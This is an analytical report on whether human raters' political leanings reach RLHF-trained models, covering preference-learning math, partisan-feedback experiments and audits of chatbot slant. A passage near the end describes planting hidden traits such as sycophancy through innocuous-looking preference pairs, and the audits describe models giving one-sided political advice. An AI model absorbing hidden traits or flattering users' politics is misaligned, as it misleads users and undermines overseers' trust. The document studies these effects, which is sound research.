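The evidence is weakest for instructions that only tell raters to be neutral, such as OpenAI's ban on favouring any political group. In the most similar studies, people told to be unbiased or to disregard something often failed to do so. These people were assessing research or deciding a defendant's guilt, so a reminder could still work better for raters, who usually have less at stake in choosing between two chatbot answers. Including a reminder takes almost no effort, but developers have no good reason to assume that it works.

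The evidence for specific rules is better, although most of it concerns agreement among raters. In the experiments on finding arguments, the choice of rule changed the gap between liberals and conservatives, so a developer would need to check each rule with raters from both sides. Rules should work best when they turn a political judgement into a question about what the text contains, as OpenAI's fossil-fuel rule does.

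The most direct evidence of reducing bias itself comes from changing the procedure raters follow. Asking people to consider the opposite made them assess evidence more evenly, and asking them to estimate other people's judgements brought Democrats and Republicans closer together. Unlike an appeal for fairness, neither method requires raters to know how biased they are. Considering the opposite makes raters check their answer to the original question, while estimating other people's judgements replaces that question. A developer that wants raters' own assessment of quality would therefore do better to start with considering the opposite, and to assign it at random so that its effect on liberal and conservative raters can be measured.

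## How much of a rater's lean reaches the trained model?

In theory, training can turn a slight political lean among raters into a strong one in the model. But when researchers have trained models on feedback from different political groups, the models have usually differed much less than the theory allows.

### From raters' choices to a reward gap

Suppose 70% of a developer's raters lean left and 30% lean right. They compare political answers that are equally good but slanted in opposite directions. Left-leaning raters choose the left-slanted answer 65% of the time, and right-leaning raters choose it 35% of the time. (These figures are invented, and the gap between the groups is about twice the 14-point gap in the earlier examples.) Across the whole pool, the left-slanted answer wins

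0.70 × 0.65 + 0.30 × 0.35 = 0.56

or 56% of the comparisons. To reproduce that rate under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model must score the left-slanted answer higher by

ln(0.56 / 0.44) = 0.24

where ln is the natural logarithm. That is a small gap, and anyone who looked at the two scores would probably call the answers equally good.

More generally, let s be the left-leaning share of the pool, and let d be how far each side's rate is from 50% (0.15 here). The pooled rate is then 0.5 + (2s − 1) × d. The formula multiplies the imbalance in the pool by the strength of the lean, so the pooled rate is 50% if the pool is balanced or if neither side leans.

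The reward model can't separate the two groups, because its input includes the prompt and the answers but not who chose between them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information "hidden context". They proved that standard training deals with it by ranking answers according to their Borda count, a measure that takes its name from an 18th-century voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that a rater from the pool prefers it to another answer:

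Borda(a) = average of P(a preferred to b) over all answers b

When there are only two possible answers, training on pooled preferences works like a majority vote. If 70 raters slightly prefer one answer and the other 30 find it insulting, that answer wins by the same margin as if the 30 had barely minded it. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off. Most of these customers don't need information about a grant for low-income students, so training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less, although nobody meant to harm poorer applicants.

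The rule also rewards tactical voting when raters rank more than two answers, as InstructGPT's raters did. Suppose a partisan rater honestly thinks the other side's best answer is the second best of four. That answer wins two of its three comparisons if the rater ranks it second, but none if the rater ranks it last. A neutrality instruction forbids this tactical ranking, but the developer would have trouble telling it apart from honest dislike.

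### From the reward gap to the finished model

The next stage can magnify a small gap. Tuning maximises the average reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and the number β (beta) sets the size of the penalty. At the best possible trade-off between the two, moving a little probability from answer A to answer B can't improve the total. That requires

r(A) − β ln(π(A) / π₀(A)) = r(B) − β ln(π(B) / π₀(B))

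where r is an answer's score, π is the tuned model's probability of writing it, and π₀ is the starting model's probability. Rearranging gives the formula for the tuned model:

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1. DPO has the same optimum.

If β is 0.1 and the starting model is equally likely to write either answer, the reward gap of 0.24 makes the tuned model exp(0.24/0.1), or about 11, times as likely to write the left-slanted answer as the right-slanted one. It therefore writes the left-slanted answer about 92% of the time, although the pool was split only 56 to 44.

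Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, derive an equivalent formula in which training raises the pool's preferences to the power of 1/β. They note that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.1, the exponent is 10, and they calculate that an 80/20 split in the pool becomes 99.9999% to 0.0001%. A model that initially favored neither side would reproduce the pool's split only if β were 1.

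A developer might accept this magnification partly because, as Slocum and colleagues point out, giving the majority extra weight removes some of the noise from raters' random mistakes. If 60% of raters spot a wrong date in one answer and the rest miss it, a good model should avoid the mistake nearly every time, not 60% of the time. But training gives a majority the same extra weight whether its members noticed an error or share a political view.

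Suppose a neutrality instruction halves each side's lean, so that left-leaning raters choose the left-slanted answer 57.5% of the time and right-leaning raters choose it 42.5% of the time. The pooled rate falls to 53% and the reward gap to 0.12, but the tuned model still writes the left-slanted answer about 77% of the time. The table shows the same calculation for other pools, with β at 0.1 throughout.

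| Left-leaning share of the pool | Left-slanted answers, full lean | Left-slanted answers, lean halved |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 77% | 65% |
| 70% | 92% | 77% |
| 80% | 97% | 86% |
| 100% | 99.8% | 95% |

In a pool of raters split 70/30, the neutrality instruction halves the raters' lean but reduces the model's by only about a third, from 42 points above an even split to 27. In a completely one-sided pool, it reduces the model's lean by less than a tenth. A developer who tested an instruction only on raters' choices could therefore overestimate how much it would help.

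If both sides lean equally strongly, a pool split evenly between left- and right-leaning raters produces a model that writes the left-slanted answer 50% of the time, whether or not the neutrality instruction works. A developer could then get the same result by reweighting an unbalanced pool. But if right-leaning raters chose the left-slanted answer 45% of the time instead of 35%, an evenly split pool would choose it 55% of the time, and the tuned model would write it about 88% of the time.

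### Where the calculation could go wrong

The calculation rests on four assumptions, none of which is likely to hold exactly: the answers differ only in slant, the reward model learns the pooled rate exactly, training reaches its optimum, and the starting model favours neither answer.

Answers usually differ in quality as well as slant. As the earlier example of raters' choices showed, a lean matters most when the answers are close in quality, and tuning strengthens this pattern. If the right-slanted answer were better by a full point of reward, the tuned model would almost never write the left-slanted one.

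The calculation leaves out balanced answers, which a model can also write. If a balanced answer scored 0.3 higher than the left-slanted one, and both were equally likely before tuning, the tuned model would be about 20 times as likely to write the balanced one. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, balanced answers were nearly as popular as answers on the participant's own side, which suggests that a mixed pool of raters might well score balanced answers highest. Magnification would then reduce slant, as long as the training data included balanced answers for raters to choose.

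The reward model is also unlikely to learn the pooled rate exactly. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey of the field, explains that the Borda result describes a reward model with unlimited comparisons and complete flexibility. Real reward models have a small sample of comparisons and must use one set of learned patterns for every prompt. If only one rater judges each pair, the data contain no 56% rate for any pair. The reward model can learn the lean only if it learns slant as a feature that many answers share, in which case the lean could also affect prompts that no rater has judged. Otherwise, much of the lean could be lost in the noise.

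An uneven start changes the result because the formula multiplies the starting model's odds by the effect of the reward. If the starting model wrote the left-slanted answer only 10% of the time, the same raters would raise that to about 55%, compared with 92% from an even start. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) describes an extreme case called preference collapse, in which the starting model favours one answer so strongly that the tuned model discards the other, even though some raters prefer it. An even start is probably unusual for political questions, since *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.88 between the stances in models' training data and the stances the models express.

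Whether training gets anywhere near its optimum is a practical matter, and experiments give some idea of the answer.

### Models trained on opposite audiences

The closest experiment to this calculation is in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026), which examines what might happen if Democrats and Republicans used different chatbots and each company trained on its own users' feedback. It is also relevant to paid raters, because it varies only the political mix of the people whose preferences train a model.

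Törnberg and colleagues took 500 Pew Research Center survey questions on which the parties differed most. A language model wrote several answers to each question, and simulated Democrats and Republicans chose between them, always preferring the answer most popular among real members of their party. The team then used DPO, with β at 0.1, to train two copies of the model, one on the choices of an audience of 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and the other on the reverse.

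If the parties favour different answers, the formula predicts that each copy will give its own audience's favourite answer almost every time. The reward gap would be ln(0.9 / 0.1), or about 2.2, and dividing that by 0.1 and exponentiating gives odds of more than three billion to one.

The team tested the copies on 160 other questions with large gaps between the parties' answers. The table shows how often the two copies chose different answers.

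| Model | Lighter training | Stronger training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.1% | 40.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 3.8% | 12.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Not tested | 20.6% |

Under stronger training, the copy with the mostly Democratic audience gave answers that were more popular among Democrats on average, as expected. This happened in all five runs for each of the three models, so random variation in training can't explain it, although it may account for some of the individual disagreements.

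Even with stronger training, the copies fell far short of a total split. This is partly because the questions were new to the models, and partly because Democrats and Republicans can share a favourite answer even when its popularity differs greatly between them. But the amount of training clearly mattered too. With equally lopsided audiences, the copies differed on only 3% or 4% of questions when training went through the data once instead of twice and changed the model in smaller steps.

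In a further experiment with a smaller model, Törnberg and colleagues gradually replaced each copy's partisan feedback with feedback from the whole survey population.

| Feedback from the whole population | Questions answered differently |
|---|---|
| 0% | 31.9% |
| 25% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 16.9% |
| 75% | 10.0% |
| 100% | 3.8% |

The fall is much more gradual than the formula predicts. If the whole population is about evenly divided, replacing 75% of the feedback turns a 90/10 audience into roughly a 60/40 one. At the optimum, a 60/40 audience of consistent partisans would still push a model to 98% from an even start, so the copies should have stayed nearly as far apart as before. Instead they differed on less than a third as many questions. In this experiment at least, the model's slant was closer to proportional to the imbalance among the people giving feedback than to the theory's steep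 curve. The team ran each condition only once, so the exact figures are uncertain.

The copies also differed more when the same audience gave more feedback. They differed on 20.6% of test questions with 10 simulated people per question, and on 32.9% with 50. The formula does not include the number of raters because it assumes that the reward is already exact and that training has finished. A developer who uses more data or trains for longer may therefore move closer to the one-sided outcome even if the raters' politics stay the same.

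Slant can also spread between political topics, so a developer can't assume that a lean in judgements about abortion will affect only answers about abortion. Törnberg and colleagues removed every question on one broad area, such as economic policy, from the training data and then tested the models on that area. Qwen's two copies still differed on 34% to 40% of questions on average, depending on the wording of the prompt, and the differences followed party lines in every run. The other models were less consistent. Mistral's copies differed reliably by party mainly on economic policy and welfare.

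Törnberg and colleagues describe the 90/10 audiences as a deliberate stress test. The simulated people never chose the other side's answer for being clearer or better supported, and nobody asked them to be neutral. Real raters would almost certainly produce weaker effects.

### Models trained on real liberals and conservatives

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany for *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. Each person rated five chatbot answers on toxicity, helpfulness, sensitivity, gender stereotyping and emotional awareness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. All the prompts concerned gender. The answers came from a model without safety filters, which was sometimes told to reply as a Republican voter or as someone who believes in patriarchy.

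Conservatives rated the answers as more sensitive and more emotionally aware than liberals did. The two groups' ratings of toxicity, helpfulness and stereotyping did not differ significantly. The lack of a difference on stereotyping is surprising given the subject, but the statistical model compared only average ratings, which can hide opposite leans, as in the earlier example of news articles.

The team then used DPO to train one model on liberal ratings of emotional awareness and another on an equal number of conservative ratings, and repeated this with seven language models. The models trained on liberal ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness, or about 5 percentage points (p = 0.010). Training on emotional-awareness ratings without dividing people by politics raised the score by 0.083 over an untrained model. The gap between the liberal and conservative models was therefore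 more than half as large as the effect of training, although the two experiments used different amounts of data. The liberal and conservative models did not differ significantly in toxicity (p = 0.500).

Liberal ratings produced the more emotionally aware models, even though conservatives gave the higher ratings. This can happen because DPO learns from how each group ranks answers, and rating everything generously doesn't change the ranking. Liberals may have had a different idea of emotional awareness, or they may just have been more consistent. They agreed with one another slightly more than conservatives did, at least about toxicity (0.39 against 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement). If consistency is the explanation, the conservative models learned from noisier ratings rather than from different values.

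The scoring method is another reason for caution. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini rated how emotionally aware the trained models' answers were. Its ratings matched those of human experts 85% of the time, but if they are closer to liberals' views of emotional awareness, they would favour the models trained on liberals' feedback. The sample was also uneven, since only 208 of the 1,095 participants described themselves as conservative or rather conservative.

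Ali and colleagues also found that training on every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, whereas training on the majority's verdict reduced it by only 0.158. Majority voting would probably also strengthen a political lean. In the example at the start of this section, suppose three randomly chosen raters judged each pair and the developer kept only the majority's choice. The left-slanted answer would then win 59% of the time instead of 56%, and the tuned model would write it 97% of the time instead of 92%.

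Another study, on a more openly political subject, found that a difference between the parties remained after training. For *Hope vs. Hate*, Pofcher, Homan and colleagues (2025) collected 3,750 YouTube comments on American news videos, most of them about LGBTQ+ issues. Given the same guidelines, a Democrat, a Republican and an independent each labelled every comment as positive, negative or neutral towards LGBTQ+ people, or as irrelevant. The team then trained a separate model on each group's labels and used the three models to classify 150,000 new comments.

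| Pair | Agreement between raters (κ) | Agreement between models (κ) |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat and independent | 0.477 | 0.670 |
| Democrat and Republican | 0.408 | 0.572 |
| Republican and independent | 0.396 | 0.573 |

The models agreed with one another more than the raters did, probably because each model learned what many raters from one group had in common and lost much of their individual inconsistency. The raters and the models labelled different comments, so the two columns aren't strictly comparable, but Republicans are furthest from the other two groups in both. Training reduced the overall disagreement but didn't remove the partisan part.

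One comment criticised the ban on transgender people in the American military and argued that their medical care was cheap. The model trained on Republican labels classified it as negative, and the other two classified it as positive.

These models classify comments rather than write answers, so the study doesn't test how much of a rater's lean reaches a chatbot. But a classifier resembles a reward model, because both learn from human judgements to predict how people would judge new text. The study also adds to doubts about using GPT-4o-mini as a judge. Without training on the raters' labels, it matched Democrats' labels 59.6% of the time and Republicans' 55.2%.

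### Can politics pass through non-political conversations?

Most prompts that chatbot raters see have nothing to do with politics. But if liberals and conservatives prefer different styles of answer, a model that learns one side's style might also pick up the political views that tend to go with it, even if political pairs were removed from the data.

In a small exploratory experiment, researchers looked for a similar effect between countries using PRISM, the dataset in which people scored chatbot answers. They used DPO to train four copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with 0.5 billion parameters, each on about 600 preference pairs from one country (the United States, Britain, Chile or Mexico). The training data excluded conversations about values and controversial topics. The researchers then compared the copies' answers to international survey questions with public opinion in each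 country.

None of the four copies showed a reliable sign of having absorbed opinions from the country whose raters trained it. All four were closer to American and British opinion than to Chilean or Mexican opinion, which probably reflects the original model. The copy trained on British choices even matched Chilean opinion very slightly better than the copy trained on Chilean choices.

The American and British copies seemed to differ slightly in style. The American copy used more colons and a slightly more varied vocabulary, and the British one used more question marks. But the experimenters measured 22 features, and about one such difference would be expected by chance. A classifier they trained to tell the two copies' texts apart was right 52.7% of the time, with accuracy ranging from 46% to 61% on different parts of the data. In one account of the experiment, they call this a statistically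 significant improvement on guessing, but their description in the other, barely better than guessing, fits the numbers better.

The null result on opinions is useful but limited. The amount and content of the training data are more likely to explain it than the model's small size, since Törnberg and colleagues found clear political differences in their mixing experiment with a model of the same size. Their model had thousands of comparisons, all on political questions, whereas each PRISM copy had about 600 pairs on everyday topics.

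Comparing countries is also a weak substitute for comparing parties. American and British raters include people on the left and the right, whose preferences would partly cancel out within each country. PRISM doesn't record raters' politics, so the experimenters couldn't separate the two groups. An experiment that trained models on liberals' and conservatives' choices about recipes and travel could still find an effect that this one missed.

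Experiments with AI judges show that it is technically possible for a rater's lean to reach the trained model. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), a language model continued lists of numbers, and another instance of the same model, instructed to love a particular animal, chose between the lists. Training the first model on these choices made it more likely to name that animal as its favourite, while training it on the reversed choices made it less likely to do so. The effect varied by animal and was weakest for pandas.

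The team calculated how much more probable each list became when the judge was instructed to love the animal, and picked the lists with the largest and smallest increases. A person wouldn't choose between lists this way, and a human rater's politics would leave a comparable trace only if they affected thousands of choices about unrelated topics just as systematically. The judge and the trained model were also built on the same language model, which may have helped the preference pass between them.

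However, a trait can sometimes be transmitted without a shared model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers selected 25,000 preference pairs from a pool of 740,000 to best transmit a trait such as sycophancy, even though the pairs seemed unrelated to it. DPO on these pairs strengthened the trait in several language models, while training on randomly chosen pairs had less effect. This makes it more plausible that ordinary-looking preference data can carry hidden traits. But the researchers searched for the most effective pairs, which a developer wouldn't do by accident.

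An experiment on sports preferences is a reason to be cautious when interpreting political changes after non-political training. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one copy of a 32-billion-parameter model to name teams from coastal states as its favourites and another to name teams from the South, using about 100 examples for each. Terry expected the coastal copy to become more liberal and the Southern copy more conservative.

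Training changed both copies' political answers, sometimes drastically. The original model almost always rated its support for gay marriage at 9 out of 9, but both trained copies occasionally gave it a 1. However, the two copies' answers were mostly similar, with no clear shift to the left or right. Both copies also became less coherent. When asked to explain a rating on abortion, the coastal copy once replied, "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection."

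The experiment doesn't directly test how raters' choices affect a model, because the training examples were questions with a single answer, not preference pairs. The Southern copy supported gay marriage less than the original model did, and the coastal copy had changed in much the same way, which points to the training itself as the cause. Someone who compared only the Southern copy with the original might have attributed the drop to Southern conservatism, and the same mistake would be easy to make in a study of raters.

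## Do audits of political slant point to the raters?

To audit a chatbot or reward model for political slant, auditors give it political questions or statements and measure whether its answers or scores favour one side. Many audits have found slant, usually to the left. Raters are an obvious possible cause, but most audits can't separate their influence from everything else that shapes a model.

The suspicion that raters contribute to political slant goes back at least to 2023, when Santurkar and colleagues compared language models' opinions with those of Americans. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* summarizes their finding as base models leaning further right and tuned models further left. Something in the tuning apparently caused the shift, but tuning includes raters' choices, the developer's guidelines, and efforts to make the model more truthful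 and less harmful. Developers usually apply all of these together, so comparing models before and after tuning can't show which one mattered. The models in that study are also long out of date.

### What do audits of recent chatbots find?

Recent audits disagree widely, even about models from the same company.

In 2025, Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford University asked ordinary Americans to rate the slant of chatbots' answers to political questions. On average, respondents rated most models' answers as left-leaning, and both Democrats and Republicans saw a left slant.

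Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, modelled a Washington Post test on their work. The model behind ChatGPT gave only left-leaning arguments on nearly every question, and gave only right-leaning arguments once. Google's Gemini gave both sides in more than 90% of its answers. Even Grok, which has a reputation for conservative views, used left-leaning arguments more often than right-leaning ones on average.

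A Swedish team came to a milder conclusion, finding that the six language models it tested often ended up near the political middle and favoured no single party. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes how the researchers gave the models 107 political issues and 77 writing tasks, including analyses, opinion pieces and social media posts. The models produced just over 148,000 texts, about three for each combination of model, issue and task. The team classified each text as positive, negative or neutral on the issue, then compared the results with what Sweden's parties had said in the 2026 election campaign. GPT wrote mostly neutral texts, while Grok differed from the other models on migration, crime and gender.

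The sharpest split comes from a test of voting advice by Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh. In October 2026 Convovo asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in 479 American races, three times per race. It told the models to name one candidate without hedging and let them search the web. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) reports that GPT chose the Democrat in 97.4% of the answers that named a major-party candidate (1,082 of 1,111), while Grok chose the Republican in 91.7% (952 of 1,038). Those percentages exclude refusals, 313 from GPT and 375 from Grok. Out of each model's 1,437 answers, the shares are about 75% and 66%.

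Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that both models often picked candidates against a district's partisan lean. GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones. OpenAI objected that the test used its developer interface and doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT, and Convovo itself found that the ChatGPT and Grok apps refused to answer the same question. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyses 250,000 conversations with its chatbot, Claude, and estimates that people asked for advice on whom or what to vote for in only about 0.01% of those in the United States.

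Developers' own evaluations are more flattering. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts on 100 topics, each written in five versions from charged liberal to charged conservative. A grader, GPT-5 thinking, scored answers from 0 to 1 for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's view
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
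- covering only one side
- refusing without good reason

Lower scores are better. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors, whose worst scores were 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3. The models were least objective when responding to emotionally charged liberal prompts. OpenAI doesn't explain this asymmetry, which could come from raters who liked seeing left-wing complaints echoed or from the models' pretraining text.

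OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers show signs of bias. Most ChatGPT answers have nothing to do with politics, so this figure understates how often political answers show bias. In Anthropic's sample, 5.75% of American conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues. If the share is similar for ChatGPT, up to about 0.17% of its political answers would show bias, which is still low but 17 times the published figure.

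Anthropic tests models with pairs of opposite requests. In an example from eWeek's *Anthropic*, one prompt might ask for an argument that the Affordable Care Act strengthens healthcare, and the other for an argument that the law weakens it. The full test has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, and AI graders check whether the two answers are equally detailed and engaged. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) lists the November 2025 scores as 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for two Claude models, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4.

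Anthropic's later scores for its own models were at least as high. *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. An article on the machine-run site The Stochastic Parrot, *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), says that the company announced 99% for its three 5.5 models in October 2026. The site could not find the number of pairs, the grader or the margin of error for that result. In its own test of two of the models, AI judges from other companies rated them even-handed on 34 to 36 of 36 pairs. Thirty-six pairs are too few to check a score of 99%, because even a perfect result is compatible with a true rate of about 90%.

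Changes to the evaluation may account for some of the rise. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the model as only slightly more even-handed than Opus 5. An earlier Anthropic system card, for Claude Sonnet 5, notes that routine updates to the evaluation had changed older models' scores.

The table puts the results for GPT and Grok side by side.

| Test | GPT | Grok |
|---|---|---|
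| Pairs of opposite requests, 2025 (Axios) | 89% even-handed | 96% even-handed |
| Political questions, June 2026 (Schaul) | Almost always left-leaning arguments only | Left-leaning arguments more often, on average |
| Swedish writing tasks, 2026 (Chalmers University of Technology) | Mostly neutral | Out of line on migration, crime and gender |
| Forced choice of candidate, October 2026 (林) | Democrat, 97% | Republican, 92% |

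### Why do the tests disagree?

The rows cover different versions of each model, but they also measure different things.

A forced choice shows how consistently a model leans but reveals little about how strongly. A model that very slightly prefers the Democrat in every race, and always names the candidate it prefers, will choose the Democrat 100% of the time, just as a model with a strong preference would. Questionnaires with fixed answers, such as the Political Compass test, have the same weakness if they offer no neutral option. OpenAI criticises them for covering only a narrow part of what people use chatbots for.

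Small changes to a forced choice can also greatly change the result. In a follow-up, Convovo turned off web search and listed the candidates' names and parties. Grok then refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, and GPT did so in 43. An auditor who ran only this version would have learned almost nothing about which party Grok favours. Because Convovo changed the search setting and the wording together, it is unclear which change made Grok refuse.

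In a writing task, the user often decides which side the answer takes. A chatbot asked for an opinion piece in favour of tax cuts should write one, whichever party it would name if pressed to choose. A model could therefore argue both sides of every issue equally well and still recommend the same party in every race. Its writing would show how well it serves users who disagree with each other, while its recommendations would show what it does when nobody has told it which side to take.

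What counts as the political centre also depends on the country. Support for tax-funded healthcare is ordinary in Sweden and left of centre in the United States, so the same text could count as centrist in one audit and slanted in another. A model could also score as centrist overall by leaning left on half the issues and right on the rest.

User ratings capture tone and word choice, which a count of positions misses. But raters have politics too, and a congruence effect could make a fair answer look hostile to both sides. Democrats in the study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also saw a left slant, which matters because they had no partisan reason to. Their ratings still can't separate slant from accuracy. If most of the evidence on a question supports one party's position, an accurate answer may look biased towards that party.

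AI graders bring in further assumptions. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* compares the company's grader with GPT-5 on 250 prompts. The graders differed most on Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes counted a pair of answers as even-handed when one was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. A low score for Llama 4 therefore depends partly on whether dodging a request counts as unfair treatment.

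Raters' political leanings would probably affect some of these tests more than others. If raters always rejected one-sided answers, a chatbot could become more balanced on open questions but still name the same candidate in a forced choice. Raters who preferred left-wing vocabulary could affect users' impressions of the chatbot without changing how many arguments it gives for each side.

A finished chatbot's answers also depend on parts of the system that no rater judged. When Convovo's models searched the web, Grok's results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers and the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%. OpenAI excluded web search from its evaluation. Anthropic rewards Claude during training for showing a chosen set of values and traits, then adds instructions on political neutrality to every conversation in its app. Claude Sonnet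 5 and two other Claude models were also more even-handed when they reasoned before answering. Two products trained on identical preference data could therefore get quite different scores.

### What do reward models favour?

Testing the reward model itself avoids most of these layers. It also avoids refusals, because a reward model returns a score for any text.

For *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements, matched by topic and as similar as possible in style and length. They scored every statement with three public reward models (RAFT, OpenAssistant and UltraRM). All three gave higher average scores to the left-leaning statements. The gap was bigger for larger models, but the models also differed in their training data and methods, so size may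 not be the reason.

Matching the statements rules out some simple explanations, such as a preference for longer texts, but it doesn't guarantee that both sides are equally well written. If GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote more convincing statements for the left, a reward model could score them higher for their quality. Fulay and colleagues checked the statements for relevance and quality, but they warn that generated text can carry the biases of the model that wrote it.

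They also estimated how the gap varied by topic. Their results give a baseline gap, apparently for one topic missing from the list, and an adjustment for each of the others. For the three public models, the baseline is −0.516 and the adjustment for taxation is +0.641. Adding the two gives a gap of about +0.13 on taxation, where a positive number means the models favour the right. The table gives this sum for several topics, both for these models and for a second set of reward models that the team trained on true and false statements.

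| Topic | Three public reward models | Reward models trained on truthfulness data |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Labour unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |
| Immigration | −0.35 | −0.10 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |

The two columns may use different scales, so only the directions are comparable. On taxation, both sets of models favoured right-leaning statements, but the reversal in the public models is less certain than it looks. The +0.641 adjustment is highly significant, but this shows only that taxation differs from the baseline topic. The sum has an uncertainty of about 0.12, by a rough calculation from the published standard errors, which is nearly as large as the sum itself. Scores that are level on taxation and well to the left on climate would fit the data about as well.

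A lean that varies this much by topic is hard to explain by party loyalty alone, because raters who simply favoured Democrats should have favoured the left on taxes too. But Democratic raters may care more about climate than taxes, so their politics could still have contributed to the lean.

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, reports a result that seems to contradict this one. Elle tested seven reward models on 493 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, on subjects ranging from politics and science to personal relationships. The models best matched the opinions of people from the American South with less formal education, a group most people would not expect a left-leaning model to resemble.

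The difference is more likely to come from the measures than from the choice of models, since both studies include UltraRM and an OpenAssistant model of the same type. Fulay and colleagues tested which of two opposing statements scored higher. Elle measured how closely the spread of a model's scores across all possible answers matched the spread of opinion in a group.

To make that comparison, Elle turned each model's scores into percentages with the exponential formula that the Bradley-Terry model uses, extended to more than two answers. The match between a model and a group on one question is then

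match = 1 − W / (N − 1)

where N is the number of answers in order (for example, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree") and W is the Wasserstein distance. W measures how far, on average, you would have to move the model's percentages along the scale to turn them into the group's. If a model gives three ordered answers 50%, 30% and 20%, and a group gives them 20%, 30% and 50%, W is 0.6 and the match is 1 − 0.6/2, or 0.7.

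With two answers, W is the difference between the two percentages. Suppose a reward model scores the left-leaning answer 0.2 higher than the right-leaning one, which gives a split of 55% to 45%. The next table compares this split with those of three invented groups. The last column shows the result if all the model's scores are ten times larger, which makes the split 88% to 12%.

| Group | Share choosing the left-leaning answer | Match, score gap of 0.2 | Match, score gap of 2 |
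|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 90% | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| Conservatives | 20% | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| A divided group | 48% | 0.93 | 0.60 |

The model prefers the left-leaning answer throughout, but when the score gaps are small, it best matches the divided group, which leans slightly right. A reward model can therefore favour left-leaning statements and still most resemble people whose opinions are split. Southerners with less formal education include many Black Democrats and many white conservatives, so their answers may well be more evenly spread than those of committed liberals.

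Elle didn't test this explanation, but it fits some of the results. Groups with more extreme political views were among the worst matches, as they would be for any model with fairly flat percentages. On a second dataset, PRISM, the overall match with the people surveyed ranged from 0.732 to 0.930 depending on the reward model, and the choice of model mattered more than the demographic group.

The ranking of groups by how well they matched was more consistent, with an average correlation between pairs of models of 0.67 across all groups and 0.83 across political parties. Elle argues that these stable rankings matter most, because preference training depends on which answers score higher rather than on the scores themselves. But these rankings are of groups, not answers. In the table, the model ranks the answers the same way in both columns, yet a different group ranks first in each. The earlier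 calculations also showed that the size of the score gap affects how strongly tuning magnifies a preference.

A close match doesn't show who supplied the labels either. Nothing in these results suggests that Southerners with little formal education rated the training data.

### What else could cause the slant?

UltraRM, the largest and most slanted of the three reward models that Fulay and colleagues tested, was trained on data that included many judgements by GPT-4 rather than by people. Any slant it learned from those labels would have come from GPT-4, whatever caused GPT-4's own slant. Developers' guidelines can also slant the labels, even when every rater follows them.

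To see whether slant could arise without subjective preferences, Fulay and colleagues trained reward models to prefer true statements to false ones. They used four datasets: facts about people and places from Wikipedia, science questions, questions designed to trip up language models, and 4,000 simple facts and falsehoods written by AI. They built the reward models on three sizes of Pythia, a family of base models whose training data are public. For each combination of dataset and model size, they trained on five different splits of the data.

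The reward models favoured left-leaning statements in 11 of the 12 cases. If each case were an independent coin toss, 11 or more would lean left about three times in a thousand. The true probability is higher because the cases share base models and test statements, but the lean is consistent enough to need an explanation.

Political examples in the training data are unlikely to have caused the lean. The team found political content in about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others, and removed what it found before training. It also checked whether false statements and right-leaning ones shared a style, such as using more negatives. A simple model that looks only at runs of up to three words should have picked up a shared style, but it showed a similar lean only for the facts written by AI, so style doesn't explain most of the result.

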